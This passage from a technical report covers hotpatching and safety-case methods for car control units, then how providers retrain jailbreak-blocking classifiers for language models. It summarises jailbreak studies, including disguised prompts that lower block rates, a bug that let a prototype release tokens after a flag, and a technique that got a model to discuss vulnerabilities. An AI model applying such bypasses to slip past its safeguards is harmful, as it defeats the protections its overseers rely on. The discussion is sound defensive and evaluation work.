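Patchlings, the hotpatching system from Liu and colleagues, is meant to save most of the checking as well as the restart. The software on a control unit consists of tasks, such as reading the wheel speeds or controlling the brakes, and most tasks repeat at a fixed interval. Before the car goes on sale, a tool inserts placeholders into the source code. Each placeholder is eight to ten lines long and sits at the start of a function or at the start of a task's startup, main loop or shutdown code. When the program reaches one, the following happens:

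1. The placeholder checks a 32-bit number that has one bit for each task. If the current task's bit is 0, the task has no patches and the original code runs.
2. If the bit is 1, the placeholder calls a dispatcher, which looks for a patch for that place in the code.
3. The dispatcher checks whether the patch lists the current task. If not, the original code runs.
4. If the task is listed, the patch runs. It can let the original code continue or skip it, and it can replace the function's result.

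The list of tasks limits where the patch applies. Suppose the detector and the braking software use the same function to copy messages, and a flaw in it is dangerous only in the detector. An ordinary fix would change the function for both, so the team would have to test both again. With Patchlings, the braking task keeps running the old function, but the team still needs to be sure that the flaw is harmless in the braking task.

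The patch could still delay the brakes by using processor time, so the manufacturer gives each task a time reserve. A task with no patches spends its reserve in a loop that does nothing. When a patch runs, the dispatcher deducts the patch's worst-case execution time from the reserve, and the task waits only for the remainder. (The published pseudocode adds this time instead of deducting it. Unless the stored value is negative, a programmer who copied it would make the task longer.)

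Suppose a task's main loop takes at most 300 microseconds and has a reserve of 10 microseconds, the value in the paper's sample code:

| Patches installed | Original code | Patches | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 10 | 310 |
| One of 4 microseconds | 300 | 4 | 6 | 310 |
| A second, of 3 microseconds | 300 | 7 | 3 | 310 |
| A third, of 5 microseconds | 300 | 12 | 0 | 312 |

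The first two patches leave the worst case at 310 microseconds, so the original timing analysis still holds. The third exceeds the reserve by 2 microseconds, so the team has to analyse the timing again. A patch that replaces old code uses less of the reserve. If the new code takes 12 microseconds and the old code took 9, the patch uses only 3.

The manufacturer has to choose the reserve before anyone knows what the patches will be. The ten-line detector patch in the earlier example needs 5 microseconds per message, so a reserve of 10 microseconds covers two messages. A flood of 40 messages in a 10-millisecond cycle would need 200 microseconds. Reserving that much takes up 2% of the processor's time, even if no attack ever comes.

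Patchlings stores its patches in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Flash can only be erased in whole blocks, and a conventional update that loses power between erasing and rewriting may leave a unit unable to start. Patchlings therefore never erases flash in normal operation. It writes each new patch after the previous one, first the code and then an index entry, so a valid entry always points to a complete patch. A power failure during a write damages at most one block, which the unit repairs when it next starts.

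### How much checking does Patchlings save?

Liu and colleagues tested Patchlings with two small operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr, on an NXP S32K148 evaluation board, which has a single processor core of a kind common in cars. The program grew by 6.45% on FreeRTOS and 6.34% on Zephyr. When the task had no patch, a placeholder took about 2.1 microseconds on FreeRTOS and 1.5 on Zephyr. When it had one, the placeholder took up to 3.9 and 3.3 microseconds, not counting the time to run the patch itself.

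These delays add up if a task calls many functions. Fifty placeholders in one cycle would add about 0.1 milliseconds on FreeRTOS, even if the car never received a patch. Manufacturers can reduce the delay by putting placeholders only in functions that seem likely to need patches, but then they can't patch the others this way.

The team repaired seven published flaws, including integer overflows and missing bounds checks, with patches of 16 to 172 bytes. Each repair took 3.5 to 7 microseconds longer to run than the official fix.

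They also patched a low-priority task while a braking task ran with a deadline of 500 microseconds, which it never missed. Writing the patch to flash blocked the processor for at most about 69 microseconds, whereas erasing a block would have taken about 5,900. This is good evidence that installing a patch need not disturb the brakes. But the patch was in an unrelated task, so the experiment did not test what happens when a patch uses up the braking task's own reserve.

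Patchlings follows many of the coding rules for ASIL D, the strictest level for vehicle electronics, but it has no ASIL D certificate. Liu and colleagues leave certification to car makers and their suppliers. They claim that Patchlings greatly reduces validation work, but they measured only memory, running time and whether the patches worked. The saving is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody compared the hours needed to validate the same fix with and without Patchlings.

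The argument for it also has a gap, because a patch that runs only in the listed tasks can still change global variables that other tasks may read. Without memory protection, Patchlings would not stop the ten-line patch from writing into the braking software's memory. It also would not catch that patch's startup fault, which destroys the first wheel-speed message. Patchlings might spare the team a new timing analysis of the whole unit, but the team would still have to review the patch, trace the data it changes and test the detector.

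Withdrawing a bad patch is also awkward. The manufacturer can send an empty patch for the same place, but this uses more flash and does not restore any data the bad patch changed.

### Restricting what a patch may contain

*Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents StackPatch, a hotpatching system for small devices such as medical monitors and industrial controllers. It can work without placeholders. Engineers set a breakpoint at the instruction where the flawed code begins, which makes the processor pause there and run a handler. The handler saves the values the program is working with, and the patch reads or changes them. The program then resumes, either at the next instruction or further on.

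One of the flaws was that FreeRTOS did not check the header length of incoming network packets. The patch reads the length from the saved values and, if it is impossible, makes the function end early and discard the packet.

StackPatch rejects any patch that contains an unbounded loop, a call to a C function or an instruction that alters the stack, the area of memory that holds the saved values. It also sets a time limit,

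*T* = *W* − *C*

where *C* is the worst-case execution time of the device's critical task and *W* is the watchdog timeout. A watchdog is a timer that resets the device if the program stops responding.

This limit prevents resets but does not guarantee that tasks finish on time. Suppose the watchdog waits 20 milliseconds and the critical task takes up to 9.9 milliseconds, so *T* is 10.1 milliseconds. If the task's deadline is 10 milliseconds, a patch that takes 1 millisecond passes the check and can make the task 0.9 milliseconds late. For safety-critical work, *W* should be the deadline, which would reduce the limit in this example to 0.1 milliseconds.

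StackPatch repaired 102 of 107 published flaws. The other five needed dozens of edits each, often in definitions used throughout the program. With up to 64 patches installed, reaching an empty patch and returning took fewer than 260 processor cycles, or about 4 microseconds on the slowest board. In a sample of twelve patches, the repairs themselves added 15 to 30 cycles on average. An older system, RapidPatch, confines patches more strictly by running them in an eBPF virtual machine. It took 4.1 to 5.4 microseconds to fix one flaw that StackPatch fixed in 2.0 to 2.8.

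For more than 90% of the 102 flaws, Zhou and colleagues took less than ten minutes to locate the flaw, write the patch and check it against StackPatch's rules. The slowest took 20 minutes. But they started from existing official fixes, and the checks do not replace the tests a medical device maker would have to run. Saving hours of preparation also helps little if the patch then waits months for an assessor.

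StackPatch keeps its patches in working memory, so they disappear when the device loses power. In a car, something would have to reload them each time the control unit started. StackPatch also supports only single-core processors. It is best suited to adding a missing check, like the one CrowdStrike's sensor needed in 2024. The ten-line detector patch would be harder, because destroying a message might require a call to the CAN driver.

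### Running the new version in quarantine

Engineers can also confine a whole new version of a component until they have seen how it behaves. *Cetratus* (Mugarza, Parra and Jacob, 2020) does this for machines that have to keep running. Mugarza Inchausti's earlier thesis explains the design in detail.

In Cetratus, each replaceable component has two partitions, one of which holds the version in use. A maintainer submits a new version, and a second person, the auditor, approves the trial. Cetratus loads the new version into the empty partition and copies over the old version's state (the values it has built up while running). The new version then runs in shadow mode. The auditor compares its outputs with the old version's and can also check processor and memory use before allowing the switch.

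The partition adds protection that ordinary shadow mode lacks. A trial rule as slow as Cloudflare's in 2019 would use up only its own allotted time, and the old version would keep running.

The protection roughly doubles the memory and processor time that each replaceable component needs, and the designer has to reserve both from the start. Quarantine also reveals only faults that occur during it. A quarantine that began during a drive would miss the ten-line patch's startup fault, which occurs only in the first few milliseconds after the unit starts.

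Cetratus is for components that are not safety-critical and leaves the safety software unchanged. It would probably suit a detector that only raises alarms, but not one that can destroy brake messages. The thesis demonstrates the method by adding encryption to a building's energy manager and a stronger authentication code to train radio messages. It does not settle how the auditor should decide that a version is good enough, and suggests regression tests and statistical methods as topics for further research.

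### Changing only a few bytes

Awadhutkar and colleagues try to leave the compiled program almost unchanged. Their method works out which bytes an edit to the source code actually affects and changes only those. In a preliminary experiment, it changed only a few bytes, while ordinary recompiling changed thousands for the same edit.

This should work well for a threshold stored as a fixed number in the program. Changing the half to three-quarters in the timing rule from the first section might alter only a few bytes, leaving the rest of the program identical to the one the team tested. The team would still have to check the new threshold for false positives.

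Ten new lines of code don't fit between existing instructions, so a binary patch would typically put them in unused memory and add a jump to them. This leaves the old code in place, but the new code still takes processor time and can still write to the wrong address.

Liu and colleagues object to any editing of compiled code for ASIL D, because it breaks the required traceability between source and machine code. For a change of a few bytes, an engineer could perhaps restore the traceability by hand and document each byte. This would be much harder for a large patch, and in either case an assessor would have to accept the manual work.

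### Safety cases in modules

Limiting a patch's scope saves little if the team has to present the entire safety case again. Mugarza Inchausti writes that recertification after a minimal change can cost nearly as much as the original assessment, or more. He calls for research into modular and incremental certification, in which assessors reuse evidence from earlier versions.

In a modular safety case, each part of the system has its own argument, and the parts rely on each other only through stated promises. The detector's module might promise that the detector:

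- uses at most 3% of the processor
- writes only to its own memory
- destroys at most three brake messages a second.

The braking module's argument relies on these promises but not on how the detector works. If a new version of the detector still meets all three, the team revises the detector's module and leaves the braking module unchanged.

The ten-line patch raises the detector's processor use to 5%, so it breaks the first promise and the team has to reopen the braking argument. If the original promise had been 6%, and the braking software had been designed for it, the patch would have stayed within the limit. As with the reserve in Patchlings, designers have to give up some capacity in advance so that later changes need less re-verification.

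The saving depends on how often updates break a promise. Suppose the detector's module contains a tenth of the evidence, and one update in five breaks a promise so badly that the team has to redo everything. The average work per update is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%

of a full reassessment. If only one update in fifty breaks a promise, the average falls to just under 12%.

The promises also have to be complete and correct. If two modules are built on different interpretations of a promise, as CrowdStrike's template definition and sensor code were, each argument can look sound on its own, so somebody has to test the modules together. A modular safety case also fails if a module depends on something that no promise covers, such as a power supply shared by the detector and the brakes.

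### Reusing a proof about a neural network

The effects of retraining a detector are harder to confine than those of a patch. But if the detector is a small network, engineers can sometimes prove limits on its decisions and reuse much of the proof after the next retraining.

Suppose a neural-network detector scores each message and blocks it if the score reaches 1. Its last layer multiplies 50 numbers by 50 weights and adds up the results. The engineers take a recorded braking message with eight data bytes and consider every message in which each byte differs from the recorded one by at most 5. There are up to 11⁸ of these, or about 214 million. They prove that for all of them, each of the 50 numbers lies between 0 and 2 and the score never exceeds 0.7. The detector therefore cannot block any of them.

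Retraining then changes each weight in the last layer by at most 0.001 and leaves the other layers alone. The score can rise by at most

50 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.1

so it cannot exceed 0.8, and the old proof still works. If the weights change by up to 0.01, the score could rise by as much as 1. The new bound is 1.7, which no longer rules out blocking, and the engineers have to examine the network again. Changes in earlier layers are more difficult because their effects pass through all the later ones, and the bound usually becomes too loose to be useful.

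A new verification can still start from the old one. Many networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once it is determined which of the two each unit does, a verifier (the program that searches for a proof) can calculate the highest score exactly. With 20 undecided units, there may be 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. To avoid checking them all, the verifier first tries to prove the limit for every combination at once. If that fails, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each behavior of an undecided unit, and tries each separately, repeating as often as necessary.

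Suppose the old proof ended with 1,000 cases. The verifier must have first failed on 999 larger cases and split each in two, making 1,999 attempts in total. After a small retraining, it can start from the 1,000 final cases, which takes about half as many attempts if they all still hold. It can save more by leaving out splits that didn't help, but it saves less if retraining has made a few cases fail.

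Halving the work helps with a small detector, but verifying a large one remains impractical because each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases. A guardrail built on a language model is far too large for a complete proof of this kind. The proof also covers only false positives on messages close to the recorded ones, so the team still needs separate evidence that the retrained detector catches the new attack.

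Engineers could make proofs easier to reuse by retraining only the last layer. That limits what the detector can learn, so the update may not be enough to detect an attack that looks very different from earlier ones.

### Which method suits which update?

| Method | New rule or threshold | Retrained model | Code patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchlings | A threshold, if a small patch can set it | Poor fit: it does not limit changes in decisions | Small fixes that fit the time reserve |
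| StackPatch | A threshold, until the device loses power | Poor fit, for the same reason | Short fixes without function calls or unbounded loops |
| Cetratus | Yes, in a component that is not safety-critical | Yes, with the same restriction | Yes, with the same restriction |
| Minimal binary patching | A threshold stored in the program | Little benefit if most weights change | Small fixes |
| Modular safety case | Yes, if the promises still hold | Yes, but promises about decisions are hard to prove | Yes, if the promises still hold |
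| Reused neural-network proof | A new threshold for the model's score | Small networks with small changes | No |

Engineers may be able to change a learned detector's threshold without a new proof. In the example, the score for the braking messages never exceeds 0.7, so the detector still won't block those messages if the engineers lower the blocking threshold from 1 to 0.75.

A hosted guardrail gains little from Patchlings or StackPatch because its provider can usually replace the whole program on its own servers. Quarantine is a better fit because the provider can run the old and new versions side by side on real requests.

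### Patches written by AI

Language models could make patches faster to write, but the patches would still need to be checked. Liu and colleagues suggest using the models for first drafts, which engineers would then verify strictly. In StackPatch, engineers still locate each flaw by hand. Zhou and colleagues say that automatic tools rank the faulty line first in only 22.3% of cases and in their top five suggestions in 46.3%. The tools they cite date from 2021 to 2024, so current models probably do better.

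A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose engineers ask a language model to stop the ten-line detector patch from writing past the end of its table when a 29-bit identifier arrives. The model adds an instruction that keeps only the last 11 bits of every identifier, so the result always fits the table. When the engineers send a message with a long identifier, the detector no longer overwrites anything, and all the old tests still pass.

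But one short identifier and 262,144 (2¹⁸) long ones now share each entry in the table. If a message with one of those long identifiers arrives just before an all-zero wheel-speed message that uses the same entry, the detector flags the wheel-speed message as too early and destroys it.

None of the limits on patches would catch this mistake, because the new instruction contains no loop or function call, takes almost no time and runs only in the detector's task. Quarantine would reveal it only if the car happened to send such a pair of messages during the trial. A test based on the original requirement would find it immediately. The detector is supposed to compare messages with the same identifier, so an engineer could send two with different identifiers in quick succession and check that both get through. If the model also writes the tests, it may repeat its mistake in them, so someone else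 should write them from the requirement without looking at the patch.

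## How fast can the classifiers that guard language models be updated?

A classifier built on a language model is too large for the complete proofs described in the last section, so its provider has to rely on tests. But the provider can replace the classifier on its own servers, and no law appears to require approval for the new version. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing an attack, then retraining, testing and releasing the classifier.

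Providers retrain these classifiers mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an answer from a model that its safeguards should have prevented. A classifier that handles plain requests well can fail on an unfamiliar jailbreak. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful prompts to a version of Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same prompts in three different ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

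### The update cycle

An update starts when somebody, perhaps an outside researcher or an analyst reading suspicious conversations, finds a jailbreak that works. One or two examples are too few to train on, so engineers have a language model write hundreds more that disguise other harmful requests in the same way. They retrain the classifier on these examples and on harmless requests. Then they measure how often the new attack still succeeds and how many harmless conversations the classifier blocks. If both results are acceptable, they release the new version, often in stages or after a trial in shadow mode.

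The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. If every role-playing request in the training data is harmful, the classifier will probably learn to block all role-playing.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this cycle works when the defender has seen very few attacks. They used six types of jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each. The best of the five defences they compared was retraining a classifier that screens each prompt before it reaches the main model. Given one example of each type, the classifier cut the success rate of those types by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

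Another defence had a language model write text-matching rules. These also worked well against the types they were written for, but lost more of their effect against the variants. Writing a new rule may be faster than retraining a classifier, but an attacker can get around the rule with a smaller change.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They adjusted the retrained classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate at the previous level, and refusals rose only slightly. This result may be too favourable because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat. The original classifier had probably never seen WildChat, so retraining partly taught it what those conversations look like. A service with different users might see more false positives.

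The experiment also gave the defender a successful jailbreak at the start, so it does not estimate how long one might go unnoticed.

### Blocking fewer harmless requests

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to retrain classifiers for entirely new dangers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then generates the classifiers' training examples from these rules, so engineers can cover a new danger by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

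With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

In a separate trial of an earlier prototype, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was a bug that let the surrounding program release up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier could not have fixed this bug, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

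Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model, which reads the conversation. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. It uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to have a single classifier of the same general kind read every conversation.

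The team ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged was lower. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions.

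Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. Their table lists a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation in production, so the rate fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computing.

It is also unclear whether the final design is harder to break than the earlier one. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the earlier design in 569,000 attempts, and one in the final design in 198,000. At the earlier rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time.

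A month in shadow mode is reasonable for a new design, but it is too long for a routine update against a jailbreak that people are already using.

### Updating again and again

A provider has to keep updating its classifier, and each update may undo part of an earlier one. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using ten months of data from 2023 with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

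They also retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current version labeled the week's new prompts as harmful or harmless, and the researchers retrained it as though every label were right. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels gave the same result.

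Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while attacks change slowly. If the detector labels an entirely new jailbreak as harmless, the next version learns to let it through. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and its data may understate how fast attacks change. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined one of just 76 templates with different harmful requests, so later jailbreaks often reused a template from the detector's training data.

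To find new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in it with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. If it does, the prompt probably contains a reusable jailbreak. The monitor produced too many false positives to be used for retraining a detector automatically, but it could flag prompts for analysts to examine.

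AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts that differ from its training data and updates itself on them, changing only a small part of the model. Yang and colleagues report that it needed a median of 2 update steps (range 2 to 38) to reach its best defence against a new attack. A step is a unit of training, so this does not show how many hours an update would take.

After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts, compared with 80% for the best version of Llama Guard. F1 reaches 100% only if a classifier catches every attack and blocks nothing harmless. A score of 85% would be poor for a public service. If half of the test prompts were harmful, a guardrail with that score could miss 15% of the attacks and block 15% of the harmless prompts.

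### A guardrail that updates itself in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a largely automatic update system at Sangfor, a security company where several of them work. From April to June 2026, the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats to the company's guardrail. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts.

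An analyst first confirms the threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system retrains the guardrail. An update has to pass these checks before release:

1. Each training example must have the right format and a correct label. A language model judges the labels by criteria drawn from the analysts' description of the threat.
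2. If the threat is a new disguise, the examples must apply it to ten categories of harm, and 20–30% of the harmless ones must resemble attacks. If it is a new harmful subject, all the harmless examples must be close to the boundary, such as advice against gambling.
3. The retrained guardrail must score at least 95 on the new threat, measured by F1, and its score on any earlier threat may not fall by more than 5 points.

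If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new examples. Otherwise, it trains the guardrail for another round and tests it again. There is also a release review, but the paper does not describe it.

After the sixth update, the guardrail scored at least 96 on six of the threats, so later updates had not erased the earlier ones. Retraining also made the guardrail less likely to block some kinds of harmless request. In one test, the original version blocked 67% of harmless role-playing requests, while the version retrained on role-playing attacks blocked 1.7%.

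The release rule covers the new threat and earlier ones, but it sets no limit on losses in general performance. After the fourth update, which added gambling, the guardrail's score on one public test of harmful content fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 77.0 with the next update. The rule's 5-point limit also compares each version only with the one before it, so a guardrail could lose 4 points in each of five updates and pass every time.

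A guardrail with an F1 score of 95 can still have a high false positive rate. On a test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests, it would score 95 if it missed 25 attacks and blocked 25 harmless requests. Wrongly blocking 5% of harmless requests may be acceptable when they were chosen because they resemble attacks, but blocking 5% of ordinary requests would make a chatbot almost unusable.

Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of the process because an attacker could send misleading examples to a system that retrained itself on whatever looked suspicious.

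### How long developers take

The most detailed statement from a large developer is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the classifiers that stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can often fix a weakness by adjusting the classifiers, which takes 1 to 10 days. A fix that requires a new kind of defence can take weeks or months.

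The retraining itself is much faster, as a comparison with Sangfor's system shows:

| Step | Anthropic, 2025 | Sangfor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the attack and collect examples | Not stated | About 2 hours |
| Write and check training examples | Part of the 30–40 minutes below | About 8 hours |
| Retrain | 30–40 minutes | About 6 hours, or 14 with the extra round |
| Test the new version | 1–2 hours | Included above |
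| Release it | Sometimes days | Not stated |
| Total | Often 1–10 days | 16–24 hours |

The totals are not directly comparable, because Sangfor's may leave out its release review. Before Sangfor had the automatic system, the same work took 40 to 90 hours per threat. At Anthropic, building and testing a new classifier takes less than three hours. Faster training would therefore hardly shorten the 1 to 10 days, most of which must go on other work, such as understanding the attack, deciding what to do and deploying the fix.

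Anthropic tested its retraining on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. It split them by date and trained a classifier on imitations of the older half. Attacks from the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. But the false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably correct this.

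The company also expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked for most dangerous questions would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each takes to fix. If one appeared every 30 days and took three days to fix, users could find a working one on one day in ten. If fixes took ten days, the share would stay that low only if new jailbreaks appeared at most once every 100 days.

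No other large developer appears to have published comparable response times. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages, starting with a fast classifier that recognises sensitive topics such as biology, but their description does not cover how quickly OpenAI updates the monitor.

There is also no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent, and CISA's deadlines rarely apply to them. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak ranks higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no deadline for finishing the work.

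### The safety margin

Developers can reduce the need for urgent updates by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones score at least 0.8 unless disguised. If the developer blocks everything above 0.5, a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.85 to 0.65 still fails. However, the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

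Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, a larger safety margin than any earlier model. Researchers at Amazon soon found a technique that made it identify software vulnerabilities its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. According to Anthropic, the technique elicited only responses within the safety margin, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

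Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The suspension lasted 19 days, but retraining may have taken much less time because the company was also reviewing the evidence with the government.

Fable 5 users could see a similar effect from its other classifiers. When developers complained about the classifiers that restrict help with building advanced language models, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted these classifiers to new threats.

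Anthropic has listed which cybersecurity requests the margin affects. The classifiers still block a large fraction of low-risk requests that could help with either attack or defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are not meant to block debugging or log analysis, but sometimes do.

A false positive does less harm here than in many other systems, because the user's request goes to a less capable Claude model and usually still gets an answer. In the first section's model, this lowers *H*, the harm from a faulty update, which justifies a quicker release. There is no similar fallback when a guardrail wrongly blocks an agent's payment.

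Narrowing the margin again took longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

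Developers can tighten a classifier against one technique faster than they can loosen it because there is less to check. When they tighten it, they mainly have to test it against that technique and measure the effect on harmless requests. When they loosen it, they have to look for any dangerous request that might now get through. Emergency updates may therefore add false positives faster than careful updates can remove them.

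### Negative flips

An update can leave a classifier's false positive rate unchanged and still block harmless conversations that the old version allowed. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 100 of 100,000 harmless conversations. The new version also blocks 100, but only 40 of them are the same. The rate is still 0.10%, but the new version blocks 60 conversations that the old one allowed.

Each of those 60 is a negative flip, an input that the old version judged correctly and the new one judges incorrectly. An attack that the old version caught and the new one misses is also a negative flip.

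These flips don't show up in average scores because improvements elsewhere cancel them out. In Anthropic's test on biology questions, the false positive rate rose by 3.6 points, so at least 36 of every 1,000 questions flipped from allowed to blocked. The number was higher if retraining also corrected some earlier false positives.

Flips can do more harm than longstanding errors because people build their work around what a service allows. A hospital might use a language model to summarise 2,000 patient records every night, with the same instructions for each. If an update makes the classifier block those instructions, all 2,000 summaries could fail at once.

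Engineers can find negative flips by comparing the two versions on the same inputs, as with the car detector. They can then add the flipped inputs to the training data and retrain, but the next test needs fresh inputs.

### How many harmless conversations does a test need?

Suppose the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.10% of harmless conversations, and the engineers want to know whether the new one blocks 0.15%. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, this would mean 5,000 more wrongly blocked each day. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is about

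*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two rates are really equal, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the rates really are 0.10% and 0.15%, the test will detect the difference four times in five. Putting in the numbers gives

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0024968 / 0.00000025 ≈ 78,000

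The old version would then block about 78 harmless conversations and the new one about 117. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. To tell a block rate of 0.11% from one of 0.10%, the engineers would need about 1.6 million conversations per version.

The time this takes depends on how busy the service is:

| Service | Harmless conversations or tasks a day | Time to collect 78,000 |
|---|---|---|
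| Large chatbot | 10 million | 11 minutes |
| Company help desk | 2,000 | 39 days |
| Hospital assistant | 500 | 156 days |
| 20 surgical robots, two operations a day each | 40 | More than 5 years |

These times apply when both versions classify the same traffic, with the new one in shadow mode. If each conversation goes to only one of them, collecting the data takes twice as long.

Testing both versions on the same conversations can also reduce the number needed. If the new version repeats all the old version's mistakes and adds its own, every disagreement is a negative flip. Six negative flips and no corrections would be significant at the 5% level, and about 16,000 conversations give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. But if the two versions make completely different mistakes, the engineers still need about 78,000 conversations.

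A small provider could test on public conversations instead of waiting for its own users, but the results may not carry over. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Public collections may also be too small. The JailbreaksOverTime data contain 19,650 harmless queries. A false positive rate of 0.10% would flag about 20 of them and a rate of 0.15% about 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

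For a physical system, engineers can replay recordings or use a simulator, with the same limits as for the CAN detectors.

### What the test misses

An update's overall false positive rate may be acceptable even when the rate for a small group is far too high. Suppose nurses account for 1% of conversations, and an update raises their false positive rate from 0.1% to 5.1% while everyone else's stays at 0.1%. The overall rate rises only to 0.15%, so even a test with 78,000 conversations has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem. If nurses account for 0.1% of conversations, the overall rate rises only to 0.105%, and the test would almost certainly miss the problem. The provider has to test such groups separately, with a large sample for each.

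A test of this size can also miss slow deterioration. If each of ten updates adds 0.01 percentage points to the false positive rate, the test will probably pass each one, although together they double the rate. Comparing each new version with one from several months ago, as well as with the previous version, would make the increase easier to detect.

Like the 3/*n* rule, the formula assumes that samples are independent. Thousands of the conversations a large chatbot collects in 11 minutes might come from one customer's automated program, so a large service should sample over at least a full day, and preferably a week.

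To check for missed attacks, engineers also need a collection of attacks, including old ones that the updated classifier might no longer catch. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the 3/*n* rule would support a success rate below 1%. But 300 variants of one jailbreak are not independent, and an attacker who sees one version fail will try something else.

A count of false positives gives every wrongly blocked request equal weight. A chatbot user can reword a question in a few seconds, but a block can leave an agent's task half finished. For agents and machines, the provider also needs to know when in a task each block occurred and what happened next.

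## What can protect the system while an update is still being verified?

A hospital that needs 156 days to collect enough conversations for a test can't leave a known jailbreak unaddressed for that long. A plant waiting for an assessor has the same problem with a flaw in its monitor. Both can use an interim mitigation, a temporary measure that makes the attack harder until the update is ready.

Most operators have choices besides installing an unchecked patch and shutting down. In the mailing-list argument about train control, Barnes wrote that "patching is just one way of managing a known vulnerability". Itai Goldman is technology chief of Miggo Security, whose researchers ran the 51-minute Drupal experiment. In a column for SC Media, he distinguishes systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated". Suppose two companies each take four days to test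 and install a patch, but one blocks the attack within four hours. Their patching times are equal, but the company that blocked the attack was exposed for only a twenty-fourth as long. Goldman wants organisations to measure both the time until the risk falls and the time until the permanent repair.

The formula for the best day to deploy gives a rough estimate of a mitigation's value. The blocking detector in that section had an expected cost of 0.42*A*, where *A* is the cost of a successful attack. A mitigation that stopped nine attacks in ten would reduce this to 0.07*A*, the same improvement as tests that find faults ten times as fast. The best day to deploy would move from day 21.7 to day 31.4, giving the engineers more time to test. This assumes that the mitigation is in place from the start and causes no harm itself.

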